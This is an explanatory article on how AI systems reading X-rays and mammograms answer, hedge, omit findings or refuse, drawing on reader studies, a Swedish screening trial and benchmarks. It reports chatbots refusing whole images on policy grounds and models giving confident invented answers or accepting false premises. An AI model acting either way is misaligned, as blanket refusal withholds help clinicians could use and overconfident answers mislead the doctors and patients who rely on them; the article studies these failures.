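# Partial answers from AI in medical image interpretation

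## What is a partial answer to a medical image?

In medical image interpretation by artificial intelligence (AI), a partial answer is output that answers some of the questions an image raises and marks the others as unanswered. The software comes in two broad kinds. Classifiers take an X-ray or scan and return a score for each disease on a fixed list. Vision-language models take images and text and respond in text, so they can write something close to a radiologist's report. Neither kind can answer every question reliably, so designers have to decide whether the software should answer anyway, decline the whole image, or answer what it can and flag the rest. Most of the evidence on how that decision turns out comes from radiology, particularly chest X-rays and mammograms.

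The decision arises only because reading an image involves many judgements. The University of Florida's *Chest*, a guide to reporting portable chest X-rays, breaks the job into a long list of yes/no items, including airspace disease, an obscured diaphragm and fluid in the fissures of the lung. The 1,473 real chest X-ray reports used in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (Rabaey, Moon and colleagues, 2025) contained 14,049 separate findings, or nine to ten per report. A finding is one statement about the image, such as "there is fluid around the right lung", and it can also state that something is absent. There is no reason to expect a reader, human or machine, to be equally good at judging all of them.

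Radiologists already have instructions to give a partial answer when they cannot give a full one. Under the American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, revised in 2025, they should answer the referring doctor's question and, if something prevents an answer, state what it is. The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2025) describes the ideal report as offering either an opinion or an explanation of limitations, with suggestions for other tests where necessary. An AI system that flags a gap in its answer is following a professional norm, though radiologists themselves follow it unevenly.

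### One X-ray, six responses

An invented patient makes the options easier to compare. A 70-year-old woman on a hospital ward becomes breathless overnight. She is too ill to go to the X-ray department, so a radiographer takes one frontal X-ray at her bedside, with her sitting up. It shows an obvious right pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall), but the top edge cuts off the tips of both lungs. Leaked air tends to rise there when a patient is upright, so nobody can rule out a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung) from this image. A vague shadow behind the heart might be pneumonia, a patch of collapsed lung, or an effect of poor exposure. The image comes with no earlier X-ray, and the request form gives only "short of breath".

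Neither defect is unusual. The American College of Radiology's *ACR–SPR–STR Practice Parameter for the Performance of Portable (Mobile Unit) Chest Radiography* calls for the lung tips to be in the picture and, at the right exposure, for the blood vessels behind the heart to be visible. Bedside pictures often don't meet this standard. Dasegowda, Kalra and colleagues (2023), in *Suboptimal Chest Radiography and Artificial Intelligence*, note that missing lung tips limit the search for a pneumothorax, and that the radiographer can often do little about it when patients are acutely sick. Sobetwa, Griffith-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of technical factors on the chest radiographic findings*, examined the admission X-rays of 100 consecutive adults with COVID-19 at a Cape Town hospital. Only four were satisfactory in every technical respect, and shallow breaths had hidden the lower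 lungs in 41. Those pictures date from the first months of the pandemic, so defects may well be less common on an ordinary ward. The two radiologists who read them scored twelve zones of lung separately and could mark any zone "unsure" while scoring the rest.

An AI system could respond to the breathless patient's X-ray in at least six ways.

| Response | Output for this patient | What the ward learns about a pneumothorax |
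|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Pneumonia behind the heart. | That there is none, which the picture cannot support |
| Partial answer with flags | Right pleural effusion. Pneumothorax: not answered, lung tips outside the picture. Shadow behind the heart: not answered, needs a radiologist. | That the question is open, and why |
| Hedged answer | Right pleural effusion. Pneumothorax unlikely. Possible pneumonia behind the heart. | That there is probably none |
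| Silent omission | Right pleural effusion. | Nothing, with no sign that anything is missing |
| Whole-image deferral | No AI reading. Image sent to the radiologist on call. | Nothing until the radiologist reads it |
| Refusal | This assistant does not interpret medical images. | Nothing, and the image goes to nobody |

A hedge states a finding with reduced certainty, but it is still an answer. For this reason, *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of why models that take images decline to answer, classifies hedged answers as "attempted answer". A hedge can be hard to distinguish from a flag, however. Rabaey and colleagues' software identified "cannot be excluded" 71 times as a phrase expressing doubt about a finding. If a report says "Pneumothorax cannot be excluded", ward staff have to guess whether something looked suspicious or the lung tips were outside the image. Adding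 "because the picture misses the lung tips" gives the reason and makes the sentence function as a flag.

Silent omission is the hardest of the six to notice, because a good report can look identical. Some radiologists list every normal structure, while others, as *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) documents, leave out normal findings and keep to a short list of what matters for the patient. Rabaey and colleagues note that when a report does not mention a finding, it is often unclear whether the finding was absent or the radiologist just did not record it. Models can pick up the habit from their training text. *MSK-LLaVA* (2026), which presents a model that reports on X-rays of bones and joints, used a prompt to rewrite reports covering several X-rays into reports on a single one. The prompt forbids any description of a backward tilt in a broken bone if the X-ray is a frontal view, since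 that view does not show the tilt reliably. This rule sensibly stops the model from inventing findings, but a model that learns from such text sees examples of leaving the tilt out and few or no sentences explaining that a side view is needed.

A general disclaimer such as "This is not medical advice" doesn't help the ward decide what to check, because it applies equally to the obvious effusion and to the lung tips that can't be seen. Disclaimers are also becoming rare. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found them on 19.6% of vision-language models' answers about medical images in 2023 and on 1.05% in 2025.

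### Why a finding stays open

The two open findings in the invented case are open for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

The lung tips are the simple case. The image does not show them, so neither a better model nor a more experienced radiologist would help. The ward needs another X-ray, aimed higher, or a different test such as a CT scan. Software can often detect this kind of gap automatically. Dasegowda and colleagues describe a commercial tool from Qure.ai that names the anatomy a chest X-ray has missed, such as the left lung tip. In other fields, the gap is known in advance. *CLASP* (2026), a system that writes reports on microscope slides, withholds a tumour's receptor status because the ordinary slide cannot determine it and laboratories measure it with a separate stain. Its developers used clinical definitions, with no training, to decide what it withholds.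 But the system handles these items only by removing content. It drops the relevant sentence types from its plan, withdraws the related claims, and deletes any such sentence that still appears. To be a partial answer, the report would also need to say that receptor status awaits the stain.

Sometimes the finding lies outside what the developers built the system to detect. A tool trained only to detect effusions and pneumothoraces cannot assess the shadow behind the heart, however clear the image is. Assessing it requires a different tool or a person.

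Missing context is often the easiest gap to fill, though someone has to find the earlier image or phone the ward. A shadow that also appears on the patient's X-ray from two years ago is probably a scar, while a new shadow in a patient with a fever makes pneumonia more likely. Both of the American College of Radiology's standards call for comparison with earlier images where these exist, and the Canadian Association of Radiologists notes that clinical context can let a radiologist offer a few likely diagnoses instead of a textbook list.

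Experts would disagree on some findings even with the same image and the full history. In Rabaey and colleagues' data, radiologists used tentative wording for 2,066 of the 14,049 findings, about one in seven. That counts doubt within single reports, so it is only indirect evidence of disagreement between readers. Where readers do disagree, passing the image to one radiologist adds just one more opinion. A CT scan, or a repeat X-ray after treatment, is more likely to settle the question.

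Finally, the model may be bad at identifying that finding. Most radiologists might look at the shadow and agree on pneumonia, while the model does little better than chance on anything behind the heart. A human reader can fill this gap today, and better training may eventually allow the model to do so. A system is also most likely to miss this kind of gap, because detecting it requires a sound estimate of the model's own reliability.

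Systems do confuse these reasons. *CXReasonAgent* (2026) describes an AI agent that uses specialised tools to answer questions about chest X-rays, and tests it on 100 unsupported questions. Fifty were out of scope, and fifty needed information the agent did not have, such as an earlier examination or a test result. The agent correctly withheld the requested conclusion every time, but its responses mostly cited restrictions of scope, even though half the questions failed for lack of information. If a doctor asks whether the heart has grown since the last X-ray and is told that the question is out of scope, the doctor may look for other software instead of supplying the earlier X-ray.

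Some evidence suggests that the reasons also differ inside the models. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, adjusted internal features of a small vision-language model to make it abstain when it should. The method worked best when the image did not fit the question or the question did not fit the answer options, and less well when the options lacked the correct answer. The test questions were general rather than medical, but the result counts against relying on a single "unsure" signal to catch all five gaps.

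The shadow behind the heart could fall under several of these headings at once. A flag that reads only "uncertain" leaves ward staff to work out whether to repeat the X-ray, look up an old one, or call a radiologist.

### Lack of evidence and policy

A system can also decline when it has all the evidence it needs. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes epistemic abstention, where a model lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer, from safety refusal, where a model declines because answering would be unsafe, even if it could comply. Declining because of a rule against interpreting medical images is a safety refusal. If a model abstains because the lung tips are missing from an X-ray, a new X-ray that shows them should end the abstention, but it should not change a policy refusal.

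In May 2025, Yudovich, Mainer and colleagues gave 16 urological images to four public chatbots (*An Exploratory Study*, 2026). Gemini 1.5 declined all 16 and Copilot declined four, each time with a content-policy message, while ChatGPT and Grok attempted every image. The models are old and the sample is tiny, but the pattern is clear enough. The researchers say the refusals reflect moderation by the platform and don't show whether the model could have read the image.

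Written policy is a poor guide to what a model will do. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, prohibit customers from using ChatGPT for Healthcare to analyze medical images and state that the company's services are not intended for diagnosis. These are rules for users and do not establish that the model will refuse to interpret an X-ray. A similar confusion arose in 2025, when rumours spread that ChatGPT could no longer give medical or legal advice. OpenAI replied that the model's behaviour had not changed, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*.

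Researchers' records don't always show whether a model declined because the image was unclear or because of a rule against reading it. Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, gave three models 705 dental X-rays and a form with one true/false field, "unable_to_determine". They counted every "true" as a refusal. GPT-5.4 produced 227 of these in 8,460 calls and the other two models produced none, but the field doesn't record the reason. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* does better, with separate labels for refusals that cite evidence, refusals that cite safety, and refusals that cite neither. But it has no separate label for a partial answer, because it gives one label to the whole response and counts any response that commits to an answer as an attempt, whatever else it declines. Scoring the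 invented case properly would take one label per finding.

When the correct answers are known, asking a model to guess on questions it refused can test whether it was over-cautious or unable to answer. *JMed48k* (2026), which presents a set of Japanese medical licensing questions, tested GPT-5 this way after removing the images. GPT-5 got 25.0% of 250 refused questions right, against roughly 20% by chance. If it had only been over-cautious, it would have scored much higher. The small excess over chance may come from clues in the question text.

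### The basic measures

Suppose an AI system looks for effusions on 200 chest X-rays, 40 of which show one. It finds 34 of the 40, so its sensitivity, the share of real cases it detects, is 85%. The other six, which it reports as clear, are false negatives. It correctly clears 144 of the 160 X-rays without an effusion, so its specificity is 90%.

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the system gives 80% confidence to each of 50 findings and 40 of them are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 30 are correct, it is overconfident.

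Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) measured it among 259 clinicians who chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. For conditions where the AI's prediction was nearly always wrong, clinicians made the right choice 62% of the time when working alone and 50% of the time when they saw the prediction.

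Coverage is the share of findings, or of images, on which the system gives an answer. If the breathless patient's X-ray goes to a system with a list of ten findings, and it answers eight and flags two, its coverage is 80%. If the system defers on the whole image, its coverage is zero. Selective prediction means letting a model answer only where its estimated reliability is high enough, and it can be applied to each finding separately. The tool in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment gave separate scores for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and could replace any of them with the message "the model defers to you".

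Coverage and sensitivity need to be interpreted together. Suppose the effusion system now flags 20 of its 200 X-rays as unanswered, for a coverage of 90%. Five of the 20 show an effusion, and the system would have missed four of those five. It finds 33 of the 35 effusions in the X-rays it still answers, so its sensitivity appears to rise from 85% to 94%. If a radiologist reads the five flagged cases correctly, the hospital catches 38 of the 40 effusions. If busy staff take a flag to mean that there is no effusion, the hospital catches 33, one fewer than when the system answered everything.

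## What goes wrong when an AI answers everything, and what is lost when it refuses?

Experiments in which researchers arranged for AI software to be wrong suggest that many readers judge images less carefully when they have the software's answers. This weakens the usual defence of a system that answers everything, which is that a person will check the answers. If software misses six of 40 effusions, a radiologist looking at the same X-rays should catch most of the six, but only if they judge the images as carefully as they would have without the software.

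### When the software misses something

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, recruited ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms (breast X-rays) unaided. Six weeks later they judged the same 60 with a commercial tool from Lunit, which scores suspicious areas from 0 to 100 and marks those that score at least 10. The researchers chose the cases so that the tool would often be wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked something in 14 others where the woman had no cancer. It was right on the other 32, marking the cancer in 26 and leaving six normal mammograms unmarked.

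On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI (about ten cancers) to 39% with it (five or six).

The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) per second with AI, against 0.47 without. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that Taib's team concluded readers searched less when the tool failed to highlight the right area. The eye-tracking only weakly supports that conclusion. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, gives median reading times of 25 to 34 seconds, so the difference is about one fixation per mammogram, which seems too small to explain a 32-point fall. Some readers may well have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the tool had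 not marked it.

False marks did much less damage. On the 14 cases where the tool marked something harmless, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%, and their fixations were slightly shorter. For one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when reading alone, but only two did with AI, which showed three false marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10. The researchers take this to mean that people can dismiss false marks, and they advise vendors to concentrate on avoiding misses. But all ten readers worked without AI first, and they may have become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second sitting, which would also lower sensitivity and raise specificity.

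When an AI tool leaves a mammogram unmarked, the reader cannot tell whether it cleared a given area or could not judge it. Readers may trust the tool anyway. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms (weak bulges in an artery) on brain scans with and without AI marks. Afterwards, many said they trusted that the vendor had tuned the software for high sensitivity, and they showed little concern about aneurysms it might have missed.

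Searching less is not harmful in itself. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support while spending more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. The same habit makes a search more efficient when the AI's marks are right, but leads radiologists to miss cancers when the marks are wrong.

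### When the software gives a wrong answer

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation bias in mammography*, tested the effect of wrong answers, whereas Taib and colleagues mostly tested missing ones. They asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and showed a suggested grade from a supposed AI beside each image. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinicians' reasoning. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists chose the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers were correct 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and very experienced readers 45.5%, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026). The experiment included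 no readings without AI, so it does not show how far the radiologists fell below their unaided accuracy.

Experts did better in Kim and colleagues' experiment, in which half of the 20 brain scans carried at least one false AI mark. Without AI, the three least experienced readers rated 63% of the falsely marked spots as certainly not an aneurysm. With the marks in view, they gave that rating to only 23%, and they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of nine. The three most experienced readers gave the "certainly not" rating equally often with or without the marks. Perhaps an expert can recognise a harmless loop in an artery at sight, whereas choosing between neighbouring BI-RADS grades is a matter of judgement, which a suggestion can more easily influence. Two of the nine radiologists also said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark they did not believe, for fear of being sued.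 Researchers have since explored that fear with mock jurors.

A general warning that an AI system sometimes makes mistakes may not protect anyone, because it gives clinicians no reason to doubt one finding more than another. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* also describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even though they knew the system was unreliable.

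A reader can also judge the findings correctly and still get the next step wrong. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) 15 invented breast cases. Each case was a written description with no images and included an "AI estimated malignancy risk" as a percentage. In half of the readings, that percentage was wrong by 33 to 80 points. Residents chose the right plan, such as a biopsy or a return to yearly screening, in 84% of readings with an accurate estimate and 67% of those with a wrong one. Almost all of the drop came from residents in their first three years, whose rate fell from 77% to 45%, while the senior residents' rate barely changed. In the cancer cases, the junior residents' rate fell from 92% to 48%.

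Residents picked the right BI-RADS category in 93 of the 150 readings where the AI's estimate was wrong, but in 18 of those 93 (19.4%) they chose a plan that followed the AI. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues infer that trainees stay independent when they classify a lesion but defer to the AI when they decide what to do, though their numbers do not support such a clear division. They report that the reverse error, a wrong category with the right plan, was rare, at 4.3%. But residents chose the right plan in 101 of the 150 readings, more than the 93 in which they chose the right category, so the reverse error must have been more common than the first. The juniors' categories also got worse, falling from 57% correct to 39%. And because no resident saw the same case twice, the experiment could not show whether anyone changed a plan.

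The 18 readings still matter because they show that residents could interpret the findings correctly and still make the wrong decision. Suspicion did not reliably prevent this either. Residents rated their confidence in the wrong estimates at a median of 2 out of 5, compared with 4 for the sound ones, so they often sensed a problem.

Some of AI's influence on readers doesn't appear in the report. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten residents read mammograms alone and then with AI. The AI changed the residents' final category in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%, usually upwards. According to Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' summary, when only the confidence changed, residents gave trust in the AI as the reason 83.4% of the time, rather than a new finding in the image.

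### How far the experiments carry over

All of these experiments on wrong output had to include many errors, because a handful of readers cannot get through enough ordinary cases to see many errors when errors are rare. Even the design that used the fewest had far more than a hospital would tolerate. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, three of them with sham AI results, and made 12 of the 90 results wrong.

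| Experiment | Readers | Cases with wrong AI output |
|---|---|---|
| Taib and colleagues | 10 breast screening readers | 28 of 60 (47%) |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | 20 residents | Half of all readings |
| Kim and colleagues | 9 radiologists | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Bernstein and colleagues | 6 radiologists | 12 of 90 (13%) |

In routine use at Northwell Health, by contrast, software that looks for clots in the lung arteries agreed with radiologists on 97.8% of 32,501 CT scans, according to Iversen (2026), in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*. Agreement is not the same as accuracy, since the software and the radiologist at this New York hospital group can miss the same clot, and a radiologist may agree because the software's result influenced the reading. Still, disagreement on one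 scan in 45 is much less frequent than an error in every second case.

The experiments can therefore show that wrong output sways readers, and roughly how much each error costs. They cannot show whether a tool does more harm than good. That depends on how often it errs, as a little arithmetic makes clear. Suppose the AI misses a share *m* of all cancers. On those, readers lose 32 percentage points of sensitivity, as in Taib and colleagues' experiment. On the rest they gain *g* points from the AI's help. Overall, the tool raises the number of cancers found only if

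*g* × (1 − *m*) > 32 × *m*

In the experiment the tool missed 14 of 40 cancers, so *m* was 35%, and the readers would have needed to gain more than 17 percentage points on the other 26 to break even. If a tool missed one cancer in ten, a gain of four points would be enough.

The calculation assumes that readers treat a rare miss as they treated frequent ones, and nobody knows whether they do. People who see an error in every second case may grow wary, and if so, the experiments understate the danger of a tool that is nearly always right. In an editorial that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna makes the related point that experienced radiologists used to a well-performing system might overlook a drop in its performance after a software update. The experiments could also overstate the danger, because Taib and colleagues' readers had little experience of working with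 AI and might learn with practice where it fails.

The mix of patients is artificial too. Two-thirds of the women in that test had cancer, whereas a screening programme finds it in fewer than one in a hundred. According to *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a reading list with an unusually high share of cancers can shift a radiologist's threshold without their noticing. Taib and colleagues compared the same reader on the same cases, which removes some of this problem but doesn't make the threshold realistic.

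Sánchez judges the evidence of harm too thin to show how big the effect is or whether it lasts, because it comes from single studies or weak designs. That seems right about the size. It is harder to doubt that there is harm, at least when the people reading the images are less experienced, because it recurs across several kinds of image and wrong output.

### What a refusal costs

The best evidence on what is lost when AI refuses comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, as would happen if the software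 refused every image.

Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading. If the software had refused everything, the programme would have found 1.4 fewer cancers per 1,000 women and needed almost 80% more reading. The funding came from the Swedish government, the Swedish Cancer Society and the country's regional cancer centres, not from a vendor.

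The researchers calculated sensitivity by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by that number plus the number of "interval" cancers, which doctors diagnosed before the next screening was due. Interval cancers were only slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, a difference that chance could explain. Most of the rise in sensitivity therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening, some of which may have been slow-growing tumours that would never have caused problems. As Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

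Even so, the trial measures the software's net effect, which the reader experiments cannot. Its totals already reflect any cancers that radiologists overlooked because the software gave a low score. In that programme, the software's help outweighed any harm from automation bias. Automation bias is therefore a good reason to find out which of an AI's answers cause harm, but not to have it refuse everything.

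*AI complements radiologists to help improve brain aneurysm detection* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that an algorithm found 55 aneurysms that radiologists had missed on CT scans, increasing the number detected by 39%. The algorithm's sensitivity was 84.6% and the radiologists' was 71.8%. These figures imply that the radiologists found about 141 aneurysms and that the algorithm missed about 30 of those. The 55 would have gone undetected if the software had refused every scan, and radiologists might have missed the 30 if they had treated a clean result as final. Aneurysms that both missed do not seem to be in the count. The algorithm helped most with emergency patients and inpatients, and only modestly with outpatients. If that holds for other kinds of image, a refusal would do more harm to a breathless patient on a ward at night than to a woman at a routine screening.

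Both of those systems answer a single question. First Read, a tool from the Israeli company Aidoc, attempts a much fuller answer by drafting a whole radiology report that covers more than 100 possible findings on a chest X-ray. The US Food and Drug Administration gave it a "breakthrough" designation in June 2026, as Reuter (2026) reported in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*. The designation is meant to speed up review but is not an approval, and the product remains investigational.

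On November 30, 2026, Aidoc released a preliminary study of more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays, which Imaging Technology News published as *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). Specialist radiologists graded finished reports without knowing which had begun as AI drafts. They found discrepancies likely to matter clinically in 2.4% of CT reports written with First Read and 4.4% of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%. Aidoc describes these as reductions of 45% and 31%; the absolute differences are 2 and 1.5 percentage points.

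This evidence comes from a company that hopes to sell the product, and it is much weaker than the Swedish trial. Blinding stops the graders from favouring the AI, but the two sets of cases may still have differed. If radiologists used First Read on easier scans, or if better radiologists used it more, their reports would have looked better anyway. A grader's disagreement is also only a second opinion, with no biopsy or follow-up to settle who was right. And a net figure cannot separate the errors the drafts prevented from those they introduced and the radiologist failed to catch. That matters for a tool that covers a hundred findings, because it could be helping radiologists with effusions while misleading them about the shadow behind the heart.

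No one in any of these studies received output that was openly incomplete. Lunit's tool either marked an area or left it blank. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists saw a suggested grade on every mammogram, and the Swedish software scored every woman. The studies compared AI answers with no AI, or right answers with wrong ones. The proposal closest to partial answers came from Gommers, who told the Radiological Society of North America that AI support could be used more selectively, only where it is likely to help. That would hide the software's output on some images without necessarily telling the radiologist why. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians did see a message in place of some predictions, but they were choosing treatments, not searching mammograms. Because readers' eyes follow the marks, a "not assessed" flag might send a radiologist to the area that needs a second look, but it might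 also make everything without a flag look safer than it is.

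## Do today's models guess, refuse or admit a gap?

Vision-language models can detect to some extent when an answer would be unreliable. But in tests from 2026, most models answered many questions they should not have answered, often with high confidence. Some refusals depended more on the wording of the question than on the image.

### Hard cases, with "I don't know" allowed

RadLE 2.0 ("Radiology's Last Exam") tests whether a model diagnoses correctly and whether it can flag diagnoses that might be wrong. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India published it in July 2026, and The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports the results. The lab gave 200 cases to 16 models and compared them with a panel of radiologists. For each case, a model had to either give a diagnosis and rate its confidence from 0 to 4, or answer "I don't know".

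For each case, a high-confidence diagnosis earns ten points if correct and loses ten if wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. Out of a possible 2,000 points, the radiologists scored 988.7 and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

A hypothetical example shows how much the rule rewards withholding answers. Suppose a model would get 100 of the 200 cases right if it answered them all, and it always states full confidence, so each answer gains or loses ten points. If it answers every case, its total score is zero. Now suppose it answers "I don't know" on 90 cases, 80 of which it would have got wrong.

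| Behaviour | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Declines 90 cases | 90 | 20 | 90 | 45% | 700 |

The cautious version uses the same underlying model but has lower accuracy and a much higher score. According to the lab, several of the real models would also have scored much better if they had declined more often. This was clearest among models that anyone can download and those with special medical training, which attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence.

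A separate index measures how well a model hands cases over to a human. It combines the reliability of the model's own answers, the share of cases it answers, and its success in passing uncertain cases to a specialist. The cautious model above answered 55% of cases and got 82% of those right, and 80 of its 90 handovers prevented an error. All three parts are necessary. For example, a model that handed over every case would make no mistakes, but it would save the radiologist no work.

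A different model led each index:

| Index | What it measures | Leader in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of cases diagnosed correctly | Google's Gemini 3 Pro |
| Confidence-weighted | Points for right and wrong answers, scaled by confidence | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 |
| Handover readiness | Reliability, coverage and handing over uncertain cases | Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed nearly as many cases correctly as the radiologists did, but its confidence-weighted score was at most 758, at least 230 points below theirs. Because their accuracy was so close, most of that gap must come from how the model handled doubtful cases.

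Accuracy has risen quickly. The first version of RadLE, from September 2025, had 50 cases and measured only accuracy. Radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. On November 20, 2025, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that the web version of Gemini 3.0 Pro got 51%, just three cases more than the trainees. Three more runs through Google's API averaged 57%, with scores between 26 and 30 out of 50, so the improvement over GPT-5 was real even if Gemini's exact accuracy was uncertain.

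Models may not get better at recognising their limits as they get more accurate. The Decoder notes that Meta nearly halved Muse Spark 1.1's rate of invented answers, because the model declines to answer more often. xAI's Grok 4.5 is more accurate than its predecessor but also gives more invented answers.

RadLE's cases are difficult by design, so its error rates are poor estimates of how often a model would be wrong on an ordinary ward. The July ranking will also soon be out of date, since developers have released newer models and the lab plans to keep adding them.

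### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that models guess because most tests reward guessing. Moon (2026) sets out the reasoning in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing, a guess never scores worse than a blank. A model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing. Developers who train and select models on such tests will end up with models that guess. The first version of RadLE had the same flaw, since it scored "I don't know" the same as a wrong diagnosis.

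One proposed remedy for guessing is to state a threshold *t* in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and a blank earns *t*. A model with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average by answering, so it should answer only if *p* is greater than *t*.

The same rule can be written with a blank worth zero. Subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* leaves a right answer worth 1 and makes a wrong one cost

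*t* / (1 − *t*)

At a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, which is RadLE 2.0's rule at full confidence. The penalty rises to three times the gain at a threshold of 75% and nine times at 90%.

The choice of threshold greatly affects the score. The cautious model in the example scored 700 with 90 right answers and 20 wrong ones. If the penalty for each error were 90 points instead of ten, it would score 900 − 1,800 = −900, and would have done better to decline every case. RadLE's rule is fairly lenient, because a model that is 60% sure of a diagnosis still gains two points on average by giving it with full confidence, although four in ten such diagnoses would be wrong. A hospital would probably want a larger penalty for missing a pneumothorax.

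Models do not necessarily respond sensibly when the scoring changes. When Kalai and colleagues stated thresholds to four leading models, the models abstained more often as the threshold rose. But at 75% and 90%, all four still scored lower than a model that never answers. The test used short factual questions without images.

Training can also change the incentive. Researchers have begun to train medical models to state confidence that matches how often they are right, as in *Just how sure are you?* (2026) and *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026).

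### When the evidence is missing from the image

RadLE's images are hard to interpret, whereas the breathless patient's X-ray is missing the tips of her lungs. For *MedVIGIL*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) created such gaps on purpose. They took 300 cases from public collections of chest X-rays and other medical images, and radiologists drew a box around the part of the image that held the answer. The researchers then made three altered versions: one with the box greyed out, one with everything except the box greyed out, and one mirrored left to right.

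Every question had five options, including a safe response such as saying that the image did not show enough. The safe response was the only correct choice when the researchers had greyed out the box. A mirrored image still had an ordinary answer, which changed only if the question depended on left and right.

In one of their examples, which is similar to the fictional patient's case, the researchers hid or mirrored the relevant area of a chest X-ray. One response gave a made-up measurement for a pneumothorax at the tip of the left lung, while another noted that the evidence was no longer sound.

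The study's main safety figure, the "silent-failure rate", comes from a different kind of question, one that assumed something false about an intact image. Such a question might ask how large an effusion is when the X-ray shows none. The rate is the share of these questions on which the model chose anything other than the safe response.

| Reader | Correct on ordinary questions | Silent failures on false assumptions |
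|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 95.3% | 5.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.7% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.0% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.0% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.0% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 59.3% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.3% | 62.8% |

These figures date from May 2026. Better models generally failed less often, but accuracy did not reliably predict how often a model failed. Gemini 3 Flash was slightly more accurate than the smaller Flash-Lite but accepted far more false assumptions.

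For the greyed-out images, Jiang and colleagues report how much more accurate a model was when only the key area was visible than when that area was hidden. They treat a large positive difference as a sign that the model uses the image, but it is also a sign of failure. A perfect reader would answer correctly when the key area was visible and decline when it was hidden. Both responses would be right, so the difference would be zero, compared with 4.5 points for the radiologist.

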